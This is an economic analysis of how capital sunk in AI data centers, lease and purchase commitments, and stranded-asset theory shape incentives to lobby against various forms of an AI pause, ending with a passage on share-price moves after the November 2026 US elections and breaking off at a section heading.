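# How Capital Sunk in AI Data Centers Shapes Lobbying Against an AI Pause

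## What a pause on AI would stop, and whose money is at stake

An AI pause is a government order, or an agreement among governments, that temporarily stops some part of AI development. Supporters expect more capable systems to bring grave dangers, including human extinction, and want time to prepare. Almost every version of a pause would affect data centers, which are large buildings full of specialised chips where companies train AI models and then run them for customers (called inference). A few American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and their contents, and have signed contracts for trillions more. A pause could reduce the value of some of that capital, which gives the owners, their lenders and anyone who built power plants for them a reason to lobby against it.

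How much reason a company has to lobby against a pause depends on which activity the pause stops and who has to keep paying for whatever it leaves idle. Some data center owners might profit, since a ban on new capacity makes existing capacity scarcer.

Capital expenditure is the money a company spends in a period on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion this way in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the industry's spending. A purchase commitment is a signed promise to pay for goods or services not yet delivered. The newsletter writer Sean found in Alphabet's filings that the company has energy contracts for its data centers with obligations as late as 2054 (*Purchase Commitments, Explained*, 2026). Companies separately report leases that have not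 yet begun, though these are also promises to pay later.

A sunk cost is money already spent that the owner cannot recover by stopping or selling. If a company pays $1 billion for chips and could resell them for $600 million, the sunk cost is $400 million. A stranded asset loses value before the end of its planned life because rules, technology or demand change. For example, a government order might shut a data center in its second year when its chips were meant to earn money for six. A ban can also increase the sunk cost. If only one company gives up on AI, it can sell its chips to a rival, but under a ban every owner would be selling at once to buyers bound by the same ban, and the $600 million resale value might fall to very little.

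### Four measures with one name

A training pause bans the training of AI models above some size and lets existing models run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, sets out a detailed version. States would prohibit any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. To enforce the limit, they would gather all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers, track chip production so that new chips go only there, and restrict research that would help developers get around the limit. Barnett would keep inference on existing models legal because he judges that these models are not catastrophically dangerous and that continued inference would reduce the material and political burden of restraint.

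Permission to keep running existing models during a training pause matters a great deal to data center owners. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a copy of the finished model can run on a few. A training pause would therefore free very large clusters for customer work, and the owners' loss would depend on how much customers wanted to use models that had stopped improving.

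The permission to keep running inference during a pause is also less secure than it looks. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so governments would have to keep lowering the computation limit to hold abilities where they were. If somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model anyway, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well. The arrangement also depends on equipment that can distinguish training from inference and that rival states trust. Companies that hope to keep selling inference through a pause would have a commercial interest in making that equipment work.

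A construction pause, as proposed in a bill in the US Congress, would ban new data centers but let existing ones operate. Companies could still train new models of any size that their existing chips can handle. The financial effect would depend heavily on how the law treated unfinished sites. By Sean's reading of its accounts, Alphabet alone held $145 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of September 2026, mostly computing infrastructure still in construction or assembly. An exemption for work already under way would protect much of that investment, which the law could otherwise freeze.

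Governments could instead limit the sale or production of AI chips. Data centers that already had their chips could go on training and serving customers, while those still waiting for chips would stand empty. A handful of factories make virtually all advanced AI chips, so Barnett thinks new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold. His proposed regime doesn't ban production, but he suggests that governments limit direct chip purchases by small buyers and steer them towards renting chips over the internet. This would send business to the largest owners of data centers.

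A full halt is an order to switch off large AI computing clusters, including those serving customers. Ordinary computing and small clusters would continue. Barnett treats this as a last resort for states that no longer trust the monitoring. They would power off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states verify it. He acknowledges that this would end the economic benefits of inference and make restraint much more costly. So although a training pause is the mildest of these measures for a company with a large inference business, it carries some risk of escalating to a full halt, which is the harshest.

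Barnett also lists developments that would make restraint hard for politicians to choose even where it was technically feasible. One is investment that assumes continued AI progress, and his example is the current construction of data centers. He treats this investment as part of society's growing dependence on AI, which he rates difficult to reverse. Another is the influence of AI companies, which he expects to lobby against restraint much as they now lobby against regulation. He rates that influence reversible in a table but gives no argument for the rating.

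He attributes the lobbying more to AI companies' leaders than to their capital. In his account, the companies select leaders who believe in advanced AI, and those leaders expect enormous personal rewards from it. The need to protect buildings and repay debts would be a separate motive, which banks, utilities and towns can share even if they have no view about AI. If that motive is strong, company influence may be harder to reverse than the rating suggests, because a new chief executive would inherit the leases.

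### How much money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors in October 2026 to expect combined capital expenditure of $720-740 billion for the year, by Fitzgerald's tally. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and over $515 billion in the first nine months. The expected total for the year is nearly three times that of two years before, according to Chang (2026) in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to its other operations.

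The sum promised is much larger. In October 2026, Bloomberg put the future spending commitments of those four companies and Oracle at about $3.2 trillion, made up of $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other orders (Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet had committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta more than $800 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the rating agency Moody's had counted $662 billion in data-center leases not yet begun at the same five companies, about half of Bloomberg's October figure for leases.

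The headline figure includes Meta's consumer hardware and the content licences that Alphabet and Amazon buy, none of which is for data centers. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Alphabet's annual accounts, put its licences at $7.7 billion at the end of 2025, less than 1% of the company's current commitments. Meta and Amazon combine such items with others, so the share of their totals that isn't for data centers is harder to judge.

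Bloomberg's count also omits existing leases and debt, and its figures for Microsoft date from the end of June, according to *3万亿美元！五大科技巨头集体为AI押上“天文账单”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Murugaboopathy, writing for Reuters in August 2026, put the lease liabilities already on the five companies' books at roughly $285 billion.

The companies also count what they owe by different rules. According to Sean, when a price or volume can vary, Alphabet reports the most it could owe, while Meta and Amazon report the least.

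| Company, 30 September 2026 | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet begun | What the commitments cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $131 billion | Computing equipment, energy, content licences, open purchase orders |
| Meta | $455 billion | $356 billion | Mostly rented cloud capacity, servers, energy, consumer hardware |
| Amazon | $160 billion for property and equipment; $95 billion for other items | $165 billion | The other items are energy, digital content and software |

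Adding the $3.2 trillion to the yearly capital expenditure would count some money twice, because a server that Alphabet has promised to buy becomes capital expenditure once it arrives. The companies' commitments may also overlap with one another's spending. Meta's commitments include rented cloud capacity, and if the provider is another of the five, the chips behind that capacity could be counted in both companies' totals.

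### Spent, owed and planned

Of these sums, planned spending would be the easiest to save under a ban. Most of next year's spending is still only planned. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion in 2027, but contracts don't cover all of it. Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant found in a July piece, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), that the cloud companies try not to buy too many processors in advance. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company could slow such purchases if demand weakened, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "If the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital." The companies could do the same after a ban on training, keeping the cash but giving up the profits they had hoped for. The chipmaker that had counted on the order would lose the sale.

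Companies have a harder time holding back money they already owe. Makers of memory chips have many willing buyers and insist on contracts of several years, usually with deposits or financial guarantees. According to Bryant, these terms make it punitive to back out. Micron, an American memory maker, has agreements of roughly five years that cover at least $100 billion of revenue. Meta reported that almost $11 billion of its cash was tied up under "multi-year infrastructure purchase agreements". Alphabet's energy contracts generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses none, and carry substantial fees for ending early.

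Yet the buyer owes most of this only if the seller delivers, so who bears the loss depends heavily on the kind of pause. Under a training pause or a full halt, the landlord can still finish the building and the memory maker can still ship, so the cloud company would have to pay for capacity it could use only in part or not at all. A construction pause would stop the landlord from finishing. The cloud company might then owe nothing, and the loss would pass to the developer and its banks. A ban on chip production would similarly shift losses to the chip suppliers. How a court would treat a government ban depends on the wording of contracts that the companies seldom publish, so the split between buyer and seller will remain uncertain until a case is litigated.

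There is one small precedent for walking away from leases. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some of its American data-center leases (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*). Their note, reproduced by investingLive (2025), put the cancelled capacity at a couple of hundred megawatts, with at least two private operators, and said that Microsoft had in some cases cited construction or power delays as justification. Tenants can also renegotiate (Axios, 2026, *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think*). Both are easier for one tenant in a growing market than for five at once under a ban, when landlords have no replacement tenants.

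The four companies' capital expenditure over their whole history has passed $2 trillion, by Fitzgerald's count, and a ban cannot undo any of that spending. It changes only what the assets earn from then on above their running costs, which economists call a quasi-rent. An owner whose investment is already complete has no orders to cancel and no suppliers to bargain with. It can accept the loss, seek compensation or try to change the rule.

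### Chips, buildings and the grid

The parts of a data center last for very different lengths of time. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The other 35% went to data centers themselves, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

Suppose a $10 billion site has the same proportions. Spread evenly over six years, the $6.5 billion of servers and networking gear loses about $1.1 billion in value a year. The remaining $3.5 billion loses $175 million a year if it lasts 20 years on average. A full one-year halt would therefore waste about six times as much on the equipment as on the building. These lifespans are accounting assumptions, and an unplugged chip wears out more slowly than they imply. It still loses market value, because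 newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

*Wall Street's $800 Billion AI Data Center Bet Is Showing Cracks* (Phillips, 2026), an article for retail investors, contrasts idle AI chips with the optical cable that telephone companies laid in the 1990s and left unused. The cable later carried the internet, whereas chips lose value like smartphones. The comparison holds for chips, but the article also calls obsolete data centers nearly worthless, which is hard to reconcile with assets that may last for decades. That claim also assumes that better chips will keep coming. If a pause limited chip production, installed chips would go out of date more slowly, and they might even rise in price if they were allowed to keep running.

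Under a training pause, data center owners could move their chips to inference. Under a full halt, they could do very little with the chips, which are poorly suited to most other computing, and the resale market would have closed. They could refit the buildings for ordinary cloud servers, though there probably wouldn't be enough of those to fill every site. The grid connection may hold its value best. Power shortages already delay projects, as Microsoft's lease cancellations suggest, so a factory or another data center might pay for a site with a working high-capacity connection. But few other users would want a connection of several hundred megawatts in a rural county.

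### Who could lose

Five groups have money or income at risk. Chipmakers such as Nvidia would lose orders, soonest from customers who are still free to slow their buying. Cloud companies and AI developers (Anthropic has large computing commitments of its own) could lose some of their data center revenue while still owing rent and purchase payments. Lenders, according to Axios, have financed data center developers and suppliers on the strength of the big companies' leases and purchase promises, and would bear losses if those promises failed or the buildings never opened. Utilities could be left with power plants and lines meant for data centers that draw far less electricity than planned, and might try to pass the cost to their other customers. Host communities would lose tax revenue and construction work, although residents who didn't want the data center might be glad to see it stopped.

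## Why owners of sunk capital lobby against a halt

Owners of AI data centers have a reason to fight a pause because it would cost them future earnings, which are large once the expensive part of the work is done. Economists teach that a rational person ignores sunk costs, so the trillions already spent on AI are not in themselves a reason. If a company has spent $42 billion on a data center and can't get the money back, the sum is the same whether the site runs or stands idle.

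### The earnings at stake

A data center's quasi-rent is its revenue minus the costs its owner could avoid by switching it off. Those costs include electricity, repairs and some wages, but not interest on the construction loan or rent under a long lease, which the owner must pay either way. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) define the term slightly differently, as an asset's value above what it would fetch in its next best use. The two definitions give nearly the same amount under a full halt, when the data center has little other use. Under a training pause it can still run inference, so the owner loses only the difference between its previous income and what inference brings in.

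A ban costs an owner far more after construction than before it. Suppose a planned site would bring in $10 billion a year above its running costs for six years. At a 10% annual discount rate, those earnings are worth $43.6 billion today. If the site costs $42 billion to build, a company that hasn't started would lose $1.6 billion from a permanent ban. A company that had just finished building would lose $43.6 billion, less whatever it could get for the parts.

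The stake in a halt is therefore the sum of the quasi-rents it removes, discounted to the present:

stake = sum over the years affected of (revenue lost − cost avoided) ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years from now. An owner who cared only about money would spend on lobbying up to the stake multiplied by the resulting reduction in the probability of a halt.

### An invented data center

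In this hypothetical example, a site earns $12 billion a year and has $2 billion of avoidable cost, which leaves a quasi-rent of $10 billion. Each measure lasts one year, and the example ignores discounting within the year.

| Measure | Revenue | Avoidable cost | Quasi-rent | Change for the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pause | $12.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $10.0 billion | none |
| Full halt | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$10.0 billion |
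| Training pause | $9.6 billion | $2.0 billion | $7.6 billion | −$2.4 billion |
| Construction pause | $14.4 billion | $2.0 billion | $12.4 billion | +$2.4 billion |

Under the training pause, the owner has to resell 40% of its capacity at half price. Revenue from that capacity falls from $4.8 billion to $2.4 billion, while the electricity bill stays the same because the chips are still running. Under the construction pause, no new competitors open, and prices rise by 20%.

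Cutting the chance of a full halt by five percentage points, say from 15% to 10%, is worth $500 million to this owner. The same cut in the chance of a training pause is worth $120 million. But the owner would pay up to $120 million to make a construction pause five points more likely.

A company that is still expanding has a more mixed position. Suppose the owner has a second, identical site due to open at the start of the year, and the construction pause delays it. The owner gains $2.4 billion at the first site and forgoes $10 billion at the second, although it may recover some of that later. If the bill exempted work already under way, both sites could earn the higher price. So the owner might fight the bill as drafted but welcome it with that exemption.

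These sums are upper limits, and industries usually spend far less. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) cites a report that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying, and an estimate that limiting warming to 2°C could strand $4 trillion of fossil-fuel assets. If those five companies held only a tenth of the assets, a year's lobbying would pay for itself if it cut the chance of losing them by 0.05 percentage points. Companies may spend so little because they doubt that more money would buy much more influence, or because they hope others will pay. The change in probability is the hardest part of the formula to measure, though economists have estimated it for the 2009 US carbon-pricing bill.

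### The sunk-cost fallacy and loss aversion

An owner can lobby against a halt without committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which is to persist with something because of what it has already cost, when its future earnings no longer justify going on. If a data center's chips are obsolete and its revenue no longer covers its electricity, the quasi-rent is gone, and a rational owner would let a ban pass and save the lobbying money. An owner who campaigned to keep the site open because it had cost $42 billion would be committing the fallacy. Some executives might well do so, particularly those who approved the spending and would have to explain the write-off.

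Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. In the invented example, the training pause costs the owner exactly as much as the construction pause earns it. An owner who considered only the amount at stake would fight the training pause as hard as it promoted the construction pause, but a loss-averse owner would put more effort into the fight. Colgan and his co-authors expect losers to respond more stridently than winners, for behavioural reasons, though they don't rule out that winners will organise to secure large gains.

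*Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) finds loss aversion plausible in some cases but hard to use for prediction, because it is unclear what people regard as already theirs. A company that has announced a data center but not built it might count the profits as its own, and would then resist a ban fiercely, although its stake in the earlier example was only $1.6 billion. Coate and Morris prefer an explanation based on past investment, which implies that resistance should grow with the amount sunk.

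### Who pays for the lobbying

A large stake doesn't guarantee a large campaign, because every owner benefits if a pause is defeated, including those who didn't help. The economist Mancur Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. A rational farmer won't pay dues to lobby for the tariff, because one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether it passes, and the farmer gets the higher price either way.

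Small groups can avoid this problem. Suppose five companies each own one of the invented data centers, and a $600 million campaign would cut the chance of a one-year full halt by five percentage points. The campaign is worth $500 million to each company, or $2.5 billion in total. None would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost, each would pay $120 million for a $500 million benefit. With so few members, each company knows that the others will notice if it drops out, and they have reason to bargain until they reach a deal. If 5,000 owners shared the same data centers equally, each would gain $500,000 from the campaign, and one owner's refusal to pay would make no visible difference.

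Collective action is even easier when members have unequal stakes, but the largest member bears more of the expense. If one company held $30 billion of the $50 billion at stake, the campaign would be worth $1.5 billion to it, so it would pay the whole $600 million if it had to. The others would then be protected for free. Olson calls this "exploitation of the great by the small" and finds it in military alliances and cartels. By this reasoning, the largest data center owners would pay more than their share of a campaign against a pause, and small suppliers would contribute little. Free riding also matters less when a company lobbies for something only it will receive, such as an exemption for one unfinished site.

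Larger groups need what Olson calls selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Some unions make membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations deduct dues from the rebates farmers receive from cooperatives and insurance companies. Without such incentives, Olson expects a large group to stay unorganised, as most consumers, taxpayers and unemployed people are.

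If a pause made AI safer, nearly everyone would benefit, but each person would have only a small influence on the outcome. Lobbying could therefore favour the owners even if the public had more to gain than the owners had to lose. People still join campaigns for a pause out of conviction, which a theory based on self-interest explains poorly.

### Why losers lobby harder

Governments give a surprising share of their help to declining industries. *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying* (Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud, 2007) lists agriculture, textiles, clothing, footwear, steel and shipbuilding as the most protected sectors in the United States and Europe, and all of them had been declining for decades. Olson's argument does not explain this pattern, because it applies to any industry with a few large firms, whether growing or shrinking. Growing industries also have more money to offer, and politicians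 should value it just as much. The paper explains the pattern with a model in which sunk costs protect the gains from lobbying.

Demand for each industry's products switches at random between high and low. The firms in an industry share this demand, so every new firm reduces the profits of the rest. The government cares about both public welfare and political contributions, and it grants an industry extra subsidies if the contributions make up for the harm to everyone else.

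Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud begin with the case where no new firm can enter. In that case, every industry lobbies. A subsidy slightly above the ideal level transfers a lot of money to firms but does little harm to overall welfare, so the contribution that buys it is smaller than the firms' gain, in good times and bad.

They then let new firms enter by paying a fixed cost that they can't recover. If that cost is $40 billion (the dollar figures are again invented), firms enter when demand is high until each is worth $40 billion. If the existing firms then win a subsidy worth $5 billion to each, a firm is worth $45 billion, but an outsider can still create one for $40 billion. Outsiders enter until the value falls back to $40 billion, and the firms that lobbied gain nothing.

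When demand is low, a firm might be worth only $25 billion. The same subsidy raises its value to $30 billion, but no outsider will sink $40 billion into a firm worth $30 billion. The existing firms therefore keep the gain, and they can go on winning favours until each is worth $40 billion. So firms in trouble have more reason to lobby.

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud acknowledge that their model has another stable outcome, in which prosperous industries lobby too. If lobbying has already drawn in extra firms, the crowded industry would suffer when the subsidies stopped, so its firms keep lobbying. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud think this outcome is unlikely to arise, because lobbying in good times brings existing firms nothing and leaves them with more rivals when demand falls. If newcomers also receive the subsidy for a while without contributing to the lobbying, the firms that pay for it are worse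 off from the start.

Baldwin and others offer only thin evidence for the role of sunk capital. In their unfinished work on American data, a fall in demand had no significant relation to lobbying by itself, but it did in some versions of the analysis when they combined it with a measure of how much of an industry's capital was sunk.

Although AI computing is expanding, the threat of a halt gives it much the same incentive to lobby as a declining industry. Competition from new firms limits how far lobbying can raise a firm's value above the cost of entry. An expanding industry may therefore have little reason to lobby for subsidies, since a tax break for all data centers would attract new builders until the benefit to existing owners had gone. But competition doesn't take away what a firm saves by avoiding a loss. Suppose a halt would reduce the value of a firm from $40 billion to $30 billion.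 If the firm defeats the halt, its value stays at $40 billion, which is too low to attract new firms, so it keeps the whole $10 billion it has saved.

Entry is also harder than the model assumes. A newcomer to AI computing needs scarce chips and a large grid connection. In *The Failure of Free Entry*, Gutierrez and Philippon studied American industries over 40 years and found that new firms used to enter more when existing firms' market value was high relative to the cost of their assets. By the 2000s that response had fallen to zero, which they attribute to lobbying and regulation. If entry into AI is similarly sluggish, existing owners can keep some of what they win, so they have reason to seek favours as well as resist losses.

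A construction pause would legally bar newcomers from the industry. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud warn that policies that protect an industry and restrict entry will attract more lobbying, because existing firms keep the proceeds. The $2.4 billion gain in the earlier example would last as long as the pause.

The model fits short-lived AI servers less well, because capital in its basic version never wears out. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud add a version in which firms gradually disappear and those that survive a slump recover by sharing the remaining demand. A full halt would leave no sales to share, and the chips' remaining earning potential would shrink each year, so owners would probably lobby hardest before a halt or soon after it began.

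### Investment that depends on policy

How much an owner has to defend also depends on what governments allowed in the past. Coate and Morris ask why policies outlive their purpose, and they find the usual answer, that the beneficiaries defend them, incomplete. A group strong enough to keep a subsidy should also have been strong enough to obtain it, so the earlier decision to grant it would have made no difference. They argue that the explanation must also include investment.

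In the model, a firm chooses between two sectors and pays a cost each time it moves. Suppose moving costs $2 billion and the firm earns $10 billion in sector A. In sector B, it earns $13 billion if the government favours B and $6 billion if not. The policy of favouring B is worth $1 billion to a firm still in A, which could earn $3 billion more by moving but would pay $2 billion to do so. The policy is worth $5 billion to a firm already in B, because without it the firm would pay $2 billion to return to A and earn $10 billion there, leaving it with $8 billion instead of $13 billion. The $4 billion difference is twice the moving cost, because the firm in B has already paid to move there and would have to pay again to leave.

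Past investment also makes the policy easier for the firm to buy with contributions. Suppose the policy costs the public $8 billion. It reduces the country's total wealth by $7 billion if the firm is still in A, but by only $3 billion if the firm is already in B, since scrapping the policy would then mean another costly move. An official who values a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of national wealth would want contributions equal to that loss. The firm will pay at most $1 billion if it is in A, which is too little. It will pay up to $5 billion if it is in B, which is enough to keep the policy, so the government keeps it only because it had it before.

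For AI, the corresponding policy is the absence of a limit on training or building. Companies have invested in reliance on that policy, and with each year of construction they would spend more to keep it. A pause imposed before the building boom would have had fewer opponents with investments to protect.

The same reasoning can also favour a pause. Coate and Morris suggest that reforms imposed as a condition of a foreign loan may outlast the loan because firms have invested in response to them. If a pause lasted long enough for companies to arrange their business around it, some would want to keep it.

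Coate and Morris's result depends on the strong assumption that only the firm can lobby. They note that if citizens could organise and make offers of their own, the government would not adopt policies that cost the country more than they brought in. Organised opponents of data centers would therefore weaken the effect.

Investors may also foresee how a government will behave once they have built. In *All or nothing*, Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020) model a government that announces a carbon tax and later departs from it, either because firms lobby or because it wants revenue. According to a press release from their institute, MCC, *Landowners play a decisive role in the success of climate policy* (2019), investors can't reverse their investments, so the government may have reason to change the policy after they have built. Investors who understand this ignore the announcement and build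 according to the tax they expect.

The only consistent outcomes are then a tax of zero or a tax so high that nobody invests in fossil energy. Neither strands any assets, although the possibility of stranding rules out a tax in between. If the same reasoning applies to AI, the present scale of data center construction suggests that investors expect governments not to impose a serious halt, and the construction itself makes a halt less likely. If investors became convinced that a halt was coming, they would stop building and have less capital to defend.

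In Kalkuhl's model, the lobbying power of those who own land and fossil resources determines which of the two outcomes prevails. The lobbying power of energy firms makes no difference, which fits badly with the idea that companies' lobbying decides the outcome. This is perhaps because firms can withhold capital before they sink it, whereas land and coal seams exist regardless. Landowners can shift the outcome towards strict policy because wind farms, solar plants and bioenergy crops raise their rents. It's hard to think of a similarly powerful group that would earn rent from an AI training pause.

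Real investors are sometimes taken by surprise, which can't happen in Kalkuhl's model. Hagen and Kollenbach (2025), in *Climate Policies, Investments, and the Role of Elections*, add elections and find that some fossil assets are stranded when the party with the higher carbon tax wins unexpectedly. They also show that a government can constrain its successor by subsidising green investment, because the successor will face a different set of owners. A government opposed to an AI pause could similarly constrain its successor by helping companies build data centers faster.

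Investors may also expect a halt to happen and the government to compensate them. *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations* (Sen and von Schickfus, 2019) examined how the valuation of energy utilities changed as Germany developed a proposal to reduce coal power. Investors took the risk of stranded assets into account but also expected compensation. An owner with that expectation may gain more by lobbying for a larger payment than by lobbying against a halt. If the owner of the hypothetical data center expects the government to repay 80% of a $10 billion loss, only $2 billion remains at stake, so reducing the chance of a halt by five percentage points is worth $100 million. Once a halt is certain, raising the repayment from 80% to 90% is worth $1 billion.

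### Owners on both sides

In the models so far, owners of threatened capital face a government. Colgan and his co-authors instead describe climate politics as a contest between two sets of owners. Some own assets that accelerate climate change, such as oil fields and coal plants, and others own assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. Each side wants policies that protect its own assets, usually at the other's expense. In AI, one side would own data centers. The other might include software companies whose products AI threatens, and also illustrators, since Colgan and his co-authors count labour as an asset.

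Owners fall on a spectrum according to what they hold and how cheaply they can get out of it. An oil company, whose wells and refineries serve only fossil fuels, is near one end. An investment fund that can sell its shares within days is near the middle. But selling an asset passes the political interest to the buyer. If a cloud company sold its data centers before a pause, the buyer would have the reason to lobby against it.

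In this account, assets also give their owners political power. Owners can spend their wealth on lobbying, and politicians hesitate to harm a large part of the economy even if nobody lobbies them. A policy that shrinks one side's assets therefore weakens that side's ability to resist the next one. Colgan and his co-authors expect the fight to become "existential" when an owner could completely lose something central to it. On that view, a full halt would be existential for a neocloud, a younger company that rents out AI chips and relies heavily on borrowed money, but not for Amazon, which would still have its shops and ordinary cloud business.

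Material interests are only the first stage of the theory that Colgan and his co-authors propose. They describe Bełchatów, a Polish coal town of 60,000 people where the mine and power plants directly employ 8,000. The town venerates the miners' saint, and its logo is an "on" button. People there would defend coal as a way of life as well as an income. Most data centers are too new to inspire that kind of attachment, and few employ enough people.

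So far, fossil-fuel companies have lobbied as the theory predicts, but van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) point out that owners threatened by climate change mostly haven't. Banks and insurers still finance fossil fuels and have recently abandoned important climate initiatives. Ski resorts have rarely become centres of climate activism, and highly exposed coastal American states still vote for politicians who deny climate change. The reason remains unclear. For AI, this means it is easier to predict who will oppose a pause from the capital they have at risk than to predict who will support one from the damage AI does to them.

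Many owners also hold assets of both kinds, so their net position matters. Von Dulong (2023), in *Concentration of asset owners exposed to power sector stranded assets*, found that power companies with more plants at risk of stranding also tend to own more alternative energy. India was an exception, with many at-risk plants concentrated among a few owners and little alternative energy. Von Dulong measured exposure, not lobbying, but owners like India's would have the most to lose, with the least alternative energy to offset their losses.

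A government can use these differences when it chooses what to ban. *Stranded Assets* (von Dulong, Gard-Murray and colleagues, 2023) recommends banning new fossil-intensive investment, partly because this may meet less resistance than putting a price on emissions from everything already built. By the same reasoning, owners of finished data centers would resist a construction pause less than a training pause. Chipmakers have sunk their money in the capacity to supply new data centers, so they would resist a construction pause more, provided that a training pause still let customers buy chips for inference.

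## How share prices moved after the November 2026 US elections

The US elections of 3 November 2026 allow a rough test of who would lose from a construction pause. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, so investors had reason to think pauses had become more likely. If the argument about sunk capital is right, shares in chipmakers should have fallen, while shares in companies with many finished data centers should have held steady or risen.

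A share price should move by the loss investors expect from a pause, multiplied by the change in the probability of a pause. A small move could therefore mean that a pause would do the company little harm, or that the vote barely changed the odds. The move wouldn't reflect anything investors had expected before polling day.

### Two days of trading

Most shares rose on 4 November, partly because the results left little room for dispute over who had won, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*. Analysts separate the effect of data center news from that general rise by using a market-adjusted return, a share's price change minus the whole market's change on the same day. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, represents the market here and rose 1.6% that day.

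| 4 November 2026 | Price change | Market-adjusted return (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | +6.7% | +5.1 |
| Amazon | +6.1% | +4.5 |
| Alphabet | +3.2% | +1.6 |
| Meta | +1.4% | −0.2 |
| AMD | +1.0% | −0.6 |
| Nvidia | −3.2% | −4.8 |
| Applied Digital | −6.7% | −8.3 |
| CoreWeave | −9.9% | −11.5 |

AMD is Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, and Applied Digital builds and runs data centers. The Information, a technology news site, reported that CoreWeave fell over 9% while Amazon, Microsoft and Google each rose over 4%. Closing prices confirm this except for Google, whose parent Alphabet closed up only about 3%. The figure for Meta comes from *Amazon, Microsoft and other tech giants close higher after Democrats' midterm sweep* (Deutscher, 2026). The article attributes this figure to "Google" but lists Alphabet separately, so "Google" is almost certainly an error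 for Meta.

On 5 November the S&P 500 had its worst day since April 2025. AP's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) and Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Plunges 1,421 Points in Tech Rout* give closing figures for most of the companies below. The only figure for Amazon is a range, given in Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

| 5 November 2026 | Price change | Market-adjusted return (percentage points) |
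| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −4.4% | 0 |
| Alphabet | −2.2% | +2.2 |
| Amazon | −2% to −4% | +0.4 to +2.4 |
| Microsoft | −3.6% | +0.8 |
| Meta | −4.0% | +0.4 |
| GE Vernova | −7.5% | −3.1 |
| Nvidia | −9.3% | −4.9 |
| CoreWeave | −9.8% | −5.4 |
| AMD | −17.3% | −12.9 |
| Micron | −17.5% | −13.1 |

GE Vernova makes power equipment for data centers and other customers. Shares in the large cloud companies fell that day, but slightly less than the index.

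That apparent success arises partly because the index includes the AI companies themselves. If AI shares make up 40% of an index and fall 8% while all other shares fall 2%, the index falls 4.4%. A cloud company that falls 3% then beats the index by 1.4 points, despite doing worse than the non-AI shares. In actual trading on 5 November, shares in makers of consumer staples such as food and soap fell only about 0.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks are sharply lower; Technology leads the decline while Utilities lags* (2026). All the large cloud companies did worse than those shares.

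Subtracting the index's move from a share's move also ignores how strongly the share usually reacts to the market. If CoreWeave normally moves twice as far as the index, the index's 4.4% fall on 5 November would account for an 8.8% fall in CoreWeave, leaving only one percentage point unexplained. On the same assumption, CoreWeave should have risen 3.2% on 4 November but lost 9.9%, leaving a gap of 13.1 points. So 4 November is much better evidence about data center policy than 5 November, when nearly everything was falling.

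The difference between the cloud companies and their suppliers remains over the two days combined. Despite the crash, Microsoft finished 5 November about 3% above its election-day price, Amazon 2% to 4% above and Alphabet about 1% above. Nvidia finished 12% below its election-day price, AMD 16% below and CoreWeave 19% below. Part of CoreWeave's fall reversed its gain on election day, which was 7.16% according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Climbs 7.16% as Nasdaq and S&P 500 Finish Higher* (2026). Measured from the day before the election, CoreWeave was down about 13%.

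Prices recovered a little on 6 November. Nvidia rose about 3%, Micron about 5% and AMD about 11%, while the S&P 500 rose 0.31% (Mollman, 2026, *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*). AMD regained roughly half of what it had lost the day before, Nvidia less than a third and Micron about a quarter. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, told Mollman that investors had priced chipmakers as if the Democratic win would end the AI buildout. AMD's quick recovery somewhat supports the idea that investors overreacted.

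### Why a construction pause might help cloud companies

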